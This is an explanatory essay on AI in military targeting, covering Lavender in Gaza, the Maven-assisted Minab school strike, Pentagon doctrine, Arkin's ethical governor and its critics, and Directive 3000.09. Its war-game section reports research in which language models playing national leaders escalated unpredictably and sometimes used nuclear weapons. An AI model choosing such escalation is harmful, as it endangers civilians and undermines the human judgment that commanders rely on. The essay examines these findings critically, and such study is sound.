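The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system existed but disagree about what it did and how officers used it. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot see the system's records, but six accounts from people with direct experience are substantial evidence.

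If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were wrongly identified as militants. The military did not necessarily attack all of them. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have checked all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of the mistakes, because most men in Gaza were not militants.

Lavender's task was also harder than finding a tank in a photograph, because membership of an armed group has to be inferred from evidence such as a person's contacts and movements. A militant's brother or landlord may have some of the same contacts and movements.

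### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that repeats reporting from The Atlantic.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people made the final decision on what to attack and when. Press reports describe a larger role for AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites the Washington Post's finding that Maven generated and prioritized targets. Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision about a list that software drew up. Maven's language functions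 ran on Anthropic's model Claude, although the company and the Pentagon had fallen out over permitted uses shortly before the war began.

Maven's contribution to the speed can only be inferred. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier campaign for comparison. Hitting that many targets also takes many aircraft and missiles, whatever software is used. Staff had prepared the opening strikes beforehand, so they had more time for each target than the 86 seconds you get by dividing a day by 1,000.

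### The school in Minab

One of those opening strikes destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that a year later the school had painted walls and a football pitch.

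AP's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* reconstructs the morning of the strike. When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, the teachers rang parents and asked them to collect their children. One father taking his son home offered two young relatives a lift, but they told him their own father was on the way, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

There is no agreed death toll. AP gives the early counts, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count, and *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (Common Dreams) gives another figure.

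| Deaths | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| At least 108 | Doctors at the local hospital on the day, who thought it too low |
| About 150, then 168 | Iranian state media in the following days |
| 156 | The prosecutor in Minab, in early April |
| 155 | Common Dreams |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg |
| More than 170 | The Atlantic, as relayed by 72news.ru |

The prosecutor gave the most detailed count: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. His total is lower than the 168 that Iran went on using, so he had not simply repeated the government's number. But four months after the attack there was still no public list of names, and the state of the bodies made counting difficult.

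Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran, and by early March a preliminary review had found that it was likely responsible. A full investigation began that month. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Around the same time, President Trump said he did not think the United States had done it.

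By October, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, planned to hold it back until after the November elections. A Pentagon official, however, said the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of finishing it, which gives the Pentagon a reason not to finish it. As of 22 November, the government had still not stated a cause, according to 72news.ru.

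A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding.

**The role of AI.** The known details come from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg. They said that in 2019 an analyst noticed the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

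The officials said that some people at Centcom had relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the school passed through Maven and that staff trusted the system to catch errors it was not catching. No public evidence shows that an AI picked the school or misread a picture of it. The mistake was years old by the time Maven received it, and armed forces have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after American databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

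Maven may still have contributed by removing the hours in which somebody might have looked at a recent photograph. Other safeguards were also weak. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the school. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken the one remaining person about a week of working day and night, compared with about 17 hours for a team of ten.

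After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly found some. So the case supports two different remedies, relying on the software less or having it do the checks that people wrongly assumed it was already doing. An automatic comparison with public maps might well have saved the school.

| | Gaza, as the Israeli officers describe it | Minab, as the American officials describe it |
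|---|---|---|
| Who or what found the target? | Lavender, from data about Gaza's residents | Intelligence staff, years earlier |
| Who or what identified it? | Lavender, with a check of about 20 seconds | An outdated database entry, which staff accepted |
| Who or what decided to fire? | Officers | Commanders, from a list prepared with Maven |
| Who or what fired? | Aircrews | Launch crews, with Tomahawk missiles |
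| Who could have stopped it? | The officer who checked the name | Anyone in the review who looked at a recent image |

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

About seven weeks after Minab, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and what is known about it comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it.

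The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop". Its new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

The same document tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

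A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official's answer doesn't specify which decisions are critical. If approving a strike is critical and compiling the target list is not, the Minab strike was consistent with the official's rule.

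The chapter about the future matters because officers learn their procedures from doctrine, and it presents human approval as a stage that targeting is moving beyond. It does not order anyone to build anything. The revision also has new material on reducing civilian harm, although it is unclear whether any of it reflects the war with Iran. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years.

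### Whether cheaper predictions make judgment more important

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think that systems like Maven will increase the need for people. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) starts from the idea that today's AI only predicts, meaning that it fills in missing information from the information at hand, as when it labels a shape in a photograph as a tank. A decision also needs data and judgment, by which they mean settling what one values and is willing to risk. When the price of one ingredient falls, people use more of it, and the ingredients that go with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink.

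A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a program gives a probability *p* that a building is military. Call the value of destroying a real target *V*, and the harm of destroying a civilian building *C*. On average, an attack does more good than harm only if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

The program has to be more than 90 per cent sure if the harm is nine times the value, and more than 99 per cent sure if the harm is 99 times the value. Better software improves *p*, but no amount of data on buildings reveals the value *V* or the harm *C*, so the machine leaves both undecided. The law of war also requires more than this calculation, since an attacker must verify the target.

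When predictions take little effort, a staff also has more decisions to make. If it finds ten targets a day and is right about 95 per cent of them, it makes one mistake every two days. At 1,000 targets a day and the same accuracy, it makes 50 mistakes a day, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation suits tasks with good data and clear judgments, such as much of logistics and administration. They recommend that people and machines work together when the data are good but the judgment is difficult, and that people decide when the data are poor and the judgment is difficult. They call it premature automation when the judgment is clear but the data are poor. Minab fits that description well, since nobody doubted that a Revolutionary Guard headquarters was a target, but the data were wrong.

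One objection is that armies may not provide more human judgment even if AI makes it more valuable. While Maven's use was growing, Hegseth cut the staff whose job was to consider harm to civilians. Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly answer that they were explaining what armies will need, not promising that armies will provide it, but then their argument gives little reassurance about what armies will do.

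A second problem is that prediction and judgment are hard to separate in practice. A program that sorts people into militants and civilians needs a cut-off score. Whoever sets it must weigh missed militants against civilians wrongly marked as militants. He does this once, for thousands of people he will never look at, and may not realise how much he has decided. The officer who later spends 20 seconds on a name sees a label that looks like a fact but depends on that earlier judgment.

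Machines may also learn to imitate judgment, since a program trained on enough of a commander's choices can predict the next one. This works for routine choices, but it is least reliable in new situations, where past choices are a poor guide. Such situations are common in war.

Michael Horowitz, whose survey on automation bias came up earlier, is more optimistic about incentives. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he argues that nobody wants weapons to work more than the military does, because soldiers' lives depend on them. That argument holds for a gun that might fire on its own side, but it is weaker for target lists, because the missiles that hit the school worked perfectly and the mistake put no American in danger. Schneider summarizes the interview by saying that the greater risk is generals "over-trusting their dashboards".

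### Language models in war games

To test which courses of action language models tend to suggest, researchers have had them play leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them neutral. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no sensible army would use. The experiment also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

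*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models then simulated such teams. Their choices were broadly similar but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to its choices, so describing the kind of officer a model should be may not be a reliable way to control its advice.

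For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London matched three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, although both options were available.

The 95 per cent figure comes from 20 of 21 games. Even if the games were independent, a sample that small would be compatible with a true rate as low as 76 per cent, which is still very high. A more serious limit is that Payne wrote the scenarios and the menu of actions himself, and a game about nuclear crises encourages players to use the nuclear options. Human players also take risks in games that they would not take with real cities at stake, and the models may likewise have treated the exercise as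 fiction.

Payne's finding about deadlines may apply more widely than his totals. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a stated deadline. A headquarters that uses AI to decide faster will tend to consult it under similar deadlines. However, none of the three experiments tested a model advising a human commander, which is how officers would use one in Maven.

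## A proposal for robots that obey the laws of war, and its critics

Officers who use Maven still approve each attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that machines might one day make that decision too, and that fewer civilians would die if they did. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims that robots could in time break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. The US Army gave him $300,000 over three years to work on the idea, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

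### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Soldiers fight while tired, frightened and often angry. Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the law under that strain, even with training. He gives several reasons why a robot might do better:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who somebody is.
- Its designers can leave out fear, anger and the desire for revenge.
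- It need not distort new information to fit what it expects, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done.
- It may have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it can combine more information before it fires.
- It can watch the soldiers beside it and report their abuses.

Some of these advantages do not require the robot to decide whether to fire. SWORDS had no soldier on board either, and its operator could wait for a clearer view. A camera can record abuses without being mounted on an armed robot. The case for letting the robot decide therefore rests mainly on the claims about emotion and perception.

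The air-defence shootdowns give mixed support to those claims. The computer on the Vincennes showed the airliner's correct altitude while crew members under stress got it wrong, which supports Arkin's argument. But Patriot's software, which is not subject to stress, still misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile.

### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an Army mental health team's survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. It was the team's first survey to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. In the table, the figures on torture come from the Sun Journal and the others from Arkin.

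| What they said | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a soldier's or Marine's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
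| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

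The survey is weaker evidence about killing. Jelinek (2007), in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, reported that officials had chosen the units with the most combat, so the results probably make American troops in Iraq look worse than they were on average, although some respondents will have kept quiet about their own abuses. Most of the answers concern attitudes, and the figure for mistreatment counts kicking a person together with breaking a door. None of the answers shows how often troops shot civilians unlawfully, or how often they did so by honest mistake. A robot without anger would not kick a prisoner, but it might still mistake a civilian for a combatant.

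Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, draws a different lesson from the same survey. In *Killing Made Easy*, he says he would rather spend the money on training troops in ethics and monitoring them. He also discusses the American historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 per cent of riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Researchers have sharply criticised Marshall's methods, but Sharkey thinks other historical evidence supports the general finding that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. Arkin also cites Marshall, as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight. But reluctance to kill can protect civilians as well as enemies, and a robot would not have that reluctance unless somebody programmed it in.

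### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's best-known design is the ethical governor, a program that sits between a robot's decision-making software and its weapons. He took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype that works in six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The robot's other software proposes an attack.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor data and maps into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The robot must also be sure enough of what the target is, and people set the required level of certainty before the mission.
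3. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks the proposal against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. **Obligations.** At least one rule must *require* the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
5. **Civilian harm.** The governor searches for a weapon and release point that would destroy the target without too much harm to civilians.
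6. **Result.** It allows the attack or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan.

A person must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility beforehand. Changing the stored laws of war takes two keys.

The limit on civilian harm depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 a low level, a 3 or 4 a medium level, and a 5 a high level. The researchers invented these limits for their demonstration.

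Many soldiers' rules permit attacks without requiring them. The fourth step makes the governor more cautious, because it allows an attack only when a rule requires it. But a soldier is free to spare someone he may lawfully kill, and the robot is not, because it fires whenever a rule requires the attack and the other checks allow it.

### A convoy between a hospital and a taxi

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The aircraft's software proposes an attack.

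No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and one of the obligations states that "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore moves on to the choice of weapon, using hypothetical figures:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of damage to buildings | Radius of civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 500 feet | 2,000 feet |

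The governor starts with the bomb because it is the most effective weapon. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital, which the law forbids, and those that would damage the flats, which would be too much harm for a target of this importance. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It counts this as acceptable harm and allows the attack.

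The governor's search has a flaw that better sensors would not fix. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the least harmful release point for it, and stops if that harm is acceptable, without checking whether a smaller weapon would spare the taxi. If each missile's result is independent, firing all four Hellfires would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴) and would put civilians in far less danger. An officer might still prefer the bomb, but the governor does not offer the missiles as an alternative.

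It is also unclear from the figures whether the program would count the people in the flats as casualties. A building 600 feet from the explosion would escape structural damage but be well inside the radius for civilian casualties. The paper does not explain how the program counts people indoors.

To reach its answer, the machine must already have data identifying the vehicles as the enemy's, the hospital as a hospital and the flats as full of people. Somebody must also have rated the convoy's importance. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is "a major assumption of this research". The governor applies the rules to a description of the scene, but it cannot check whether the description is true. If somebody had entered the Uruzgan convoy as hostile with high certainty, the governor might have allowed that attack too.

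### Whether a machine can recognise a civilian

Sharkey first objects that nobody can give a robot an adequate description of a civilian. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the laws of war define a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. A robot's sensors may detect a human being, but recognising a fighter in an insurgency requires understanding what that person intends. Sharkey gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

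Arkin's prototype held fire in a simulation where enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. It did so because the cemetery counted as cultural property, not because the soldiers were mourning.

The lack of a definition matters less than it did when Sharkey wrote, because image-recognition software now learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write down what a tank looks like. But a fighter and a civilian can look identical, and whoever labels the examples has to know which is which.

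The certainty threshold is also harder to apply than it seems. Suppose a program was trained in a place where half the armed men were fighters, and it calculates from a picture a 95 per cent probability that an armed man in a new town is a fighter. If only one in 50 armed men there is a fighter, the probability should be only 28 per cent, because the odds fall from 19:1 to 19:49. A robot that did not adjust for this could meet a strict threshold and still be wrong most of the time.

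Arkin accepts that recognition is an unsolved problem, and his later proposals are more modest. Arkin (2015) would restrict such robots to specialised missions such as fighting snipers, clearing rooms and guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone. He wants them to work beside soldiers in intense wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, so that they meet fewer civilians.

Most of these limits make recognition easier, though clearing rooms is an odd choice because a family may be inside. The limits also weaken his original argument. He justified the robots by citing a survey of abuses in a counterinsurgency, but he now excludes robots from that kind of war. They would also have less opportunity to save civilians in places where few are present.

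John Canning, a US Navy engineer quoted by Sharkey, suggested another limit, which is to "let machines target other machines" and leave people to target people. This can work against mortar shells, as the C-RAM defense system shows. Sharkey doubts that it would work on a street, because a robot usually cannot hit a rifle without hitting the person holding it. He also imagines a robot killing a little girl because it mistakes the ice cream she points at it for a weapon.

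Better technology could overcome much of this objection, at least for uniformed soldiers and military vehicles in places with few civilians. To identify an insurgent in ordinary clothes, a robot would also need evidence about his intentions, which even a perfect camera might not provide.

### Who weighs the civilian lives

Proportionality raises a different problem, because it requires a judgment about value. Sharkey argues that no one has an objective measure of how many civilian deaths killing an insurgent can justify. Commanders have to make that judgment anyway, and he admits that their answers are subjective.

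People in effect make this judgment beforehand, when they rate the target's importance and set the limit on harm. The governor then looks for an attack within that limit. Software may be good at estimating a blast or finding a safer release point. But a convoy may lose its military value within hours if the battle moves on, and the governor would keep applying the old rating until somebody changed it.

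An army could avoid much of the problem by rating every target 1, so the robot could fire only when it expected no civilian harm. This is a workable answer to Sharkey, but it would rule out many attacks that the law allows, and the robot would still have to recognise civilians.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they did. He thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a robot makes its own choices in situations nobody foresaw, its programmer did not make those choices and its commander could not control them. Nobody can punish the robot either, because, as Sharkey points out, it would not care about being switched off.

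Arkin's answer is to settle responsibility before the mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype "responsibility advisor", which shows operators what they are accepting responsibility for when they deploy the robot. This could work well against deliberate crimes. Arkin told Ubois in an interview about the project that if somebody had deliberately disabled the legal limits, there should be a clear line of responsibility for the war crime.

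The advisor helps less when a robot kills civilians because of a fault nobody could have expected. Accepting responsibility gives the operator no extra control over the machine, and may only make him a convenient person to blame. But gaps in accountability also exist when people make the decisions, as they did after the Vincennes shootdown and the Kabul strike. Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war must leave such gaps, whether or not AI caused them.

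In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They ask instead whether killer robots would distribute the risks of war fairly, and argue that some could be permissible.

Records of what a robot detected and which rule it applied can help an inquiry, as the tapes from the Vincennes did, but people still have to decide who should be responsible. A government can make a commander or manufacturer liable in advance, but Sparrow was concerned with who deserves blame, and someone can owe compensation without deserving blame.

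People may also blame the machine. In an online opinion survey for the same Army project, 40 per cent of respondents held an autonomous robot responsible for its own lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent (Arkin, 2009, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*). Most respondents were young men from the United States or Western Europe, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. Sharkey feared that talk of an "artificial conscience" would encourage people to blame the machine and let commanders escape responsibility.

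### Whether accuracy would make it right

Objections based on what machines cannot do may no longer hold as the technology improves. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any rule based on current technology.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch object to letting robots kill on grounds that would apply even if the robots always chose lawful targets. Asaro argues that people have a moral duty not to give an unsupervised machine the authority to kill, because someone must consider whether each particular death is justified, and a program that matches data to a rule does not do that. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so being killed by one is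 an affront to human dignity.

One reply is that war already kills people without considering them individually. An artillery crew may never see the men it shells. Asaro could answer that the crew at least decided to fire, but somebody also decided to send the robot.

Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, thinks the dignity objection is strongest if the robot itself is the killer. If a commander is only using the robot to kill, the objection depends on convention, meaning what people happen to regard as respectful, as with customs for treating an enemy's body. Sparrow concludes that the objection's foundations are weaker than critics have claimed but strong enough to support a ban.

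In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare these weapons with an imagined soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally, when real soldiers often do neither. The Uruzgan transcript supports his point. But his argument works best against claims that people apply the law better than machines. If the wrong lies in having no person make the decision, a poor human decision may still differ in kind from none.

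The effect of emotion is also harder to judge than Arkin's argument suggests. Sharkey notes that a robot without anger also lacks sympathy and remorse. *Crimes of dispassion* adds that some of the worst violence in modern history, including genocide, was systematic and not a product of rage. A soldier may refuse an order to massacre villagers. The governor would block the attack too, but only as long as the people who hold the two keys leave its prohibitions in place, and a government that wanted a massacre could change them.

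If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, banning them on grounds of dignity would mean accepting the additional deaths soldiers would cause so that people, not machines, make the decisions to kill. People would disagree about whether to accept that, and better sensors could not settle the disagreement.

### A Ranger officer's mistake

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, bases his case for leaving decisions to people on a decision of his own that went wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Twenty hours in, intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot,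 and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He argues that soldiers on the ground have to infer what people intend, which takes judgment, and that AI can only compute.

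His example only partly supports this conclusion. All his information agreed and was still wrong, so a machine with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. This is a good reason not to trust a machine just because its sources agree, but it does not show that a person judges better, since human judgment failed that day too. To show that, he would need a case in which someone rightly distrusted the information, as the F-15 pilots near Kunduz did when they doubted the order to bomb the crowd.

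The example better supports two other arguments. Ramos could take responsibility at once, which Sparrow says a robot cannot do. Ramos also thinks software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. A program that tracked every Ranger's position could have warned him or blocked the shot without having the power to initiate one.

Arkin's governor only checks proposed attacks, so it could also check those proposed by a human shooter. Arkin himself suggests ethical advisory systems for soldiers, and weapons that decide when *not* to fire. On this point, he and Ramos agree more than their conclusions suggest. A machine that can only block attacks raises fewer of the critics' objections, because a person still has to decide to kill. It can still do harm, for example by stopping a soldier from defending himself.

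### What has been built and tested

The Army project produced prototypes that ran in simulation. Besides the governor and the responsibility advisor, Arkin's team built an "ethical adaptor", which used a model of guilt to change a simulated robot's behaviour. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system. In 2015 Arkin was still calling for a long research programme and supported a moratorium on such weapons until researchers had shown that the weapons could protect civilians.

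Real weapons that choose their own targets have used much simpler tests. Sharkey describes the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four warheads, each with an infrared sensor that detects hot objects such as vehicles and a laser that measures their shape. He writes that if it were dropped on a town, it would destroy buses and cars. Armed forces have since adopted machine learning for far more tasks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers its spread into less controlled settings a more urgent concern than autonomy.

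Arkin's central claim is that machines could distinguish fighters from civilians better than soldiers can. Neither his papers nor Sharkey's report a test of machines and soldiers on the same scenes. The comparison in which human analysts did better than Maven is closer to such a test, but it covered objects in images, and its figures are old. Lavender's reported error rate concerned people, but there was no figure for analysts working alone. Public evidence of this kind cannot show that Arkin is right or rule out that machines will someday reach his standard.

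A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, sensors and amount of time. It would count missed fighters as well as civilians shot, because a machine that never fired would shoot no civilians. It would also need many scenes. If soldiers wrongly shot civilians in 2 per cent of scenes and a machine did so in 1 per cent, each would have to judge about 2,300 scenes to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

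Bo disputes the framing "Humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). One reason to share her doubt is that people choose a weapon's targets and limits even when it fires by itself, so its record partly reflects their choices. A more useful test would compare unaided soldiers, soldiers with a program that can block their shots, and a machine that fires by itself. If the blocking program saved as many civilians as the autonomous machine, Arkin's humanitarian argument would give an army no reason to let the machine decide to kill.

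## Rules that say what people must decide

Arkin wanted to build limits on force into a robot's software. Governments have mostly written their limits for people, such as the officials who approve a weapon and the commanders who use it. These rules differ in how much a person must decide and how far ahead of the attack. The differences are easiest to see when each rule is applied to the same weapon.

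Suppose a commander sends a Harpy-type loitering munition against air-defence radars around a town. Harpy can circle for up to two and a half hours, according to WJLTA's *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021). At launch, the only radar the crew know of stands in an empty field. An hour later the enemy drives that radar into a yard beside a clinic and switches it on. The munition recognises the signal but cannot detect the clinic, and the crew have no link to call it off.

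### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. As Lawfare explains, it sets out which weapons need a review on top of the usual procedures. It does not prohibit any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, says in War on the Rocks that the original was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons and that it was widely misunderstood. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited them.

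Besides autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once activated, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines two related categories:

- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is one that its operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

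Some semi-autonomous weapons cannot be stopped after launch. Horowitz described one to Schneider, a missile from the 1980s that a pilot launches at a radar he believes is there. Partway through its flight, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it without supervision. Horowitz notes that "maybe that radar is on top of a school". The missile can still count as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the radar.

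The munition over the town is autonomous because its crew chose a kind of radar and an area to search. If they had sent the same munition only against the radar in the field, it would have worked much more like Horowitz's missile. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions because many existing weapons fit more than one of them in this way.

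### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons escape

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches the troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials look at the testing, the legal review and the risk of failure. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or prompt an operator for instructions.

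Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they shoot at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

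The second exemption covers Phalanx and C-RAM. It reflects the same distinction between targeting shells and targeting people that made C-RAM easier to accept than an armed robot on a street. No exemption covers munitions that search for radars, so the one over the town would need both approvals.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The physicist Mark Gubrud criticised the 2012 version of the directive for allowing this, but he was more worried about semi-autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2015) wrote that the directive gave them "a green light", including those meant to kill people. Under the directive's definitions, a drone that finishes an attack after its pilot has marked the target, like those in Ukraine, probably needs no special review. That is reasonable as long as the drone hits what the pilot marked, but a review would have been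 a chance to check how often it does.

The 2023 revision changed little. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the official announcement, says that the core of the directive stayed the same. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He added that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, so researchers can build and try out an autonomous weapon before anybody has to decide whether to develop it. The Arms Control Association read the new text as an attempt to make deployment easier by clarifying the process a weapon has to go through.

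### Why "appropriate" judgment is not approval

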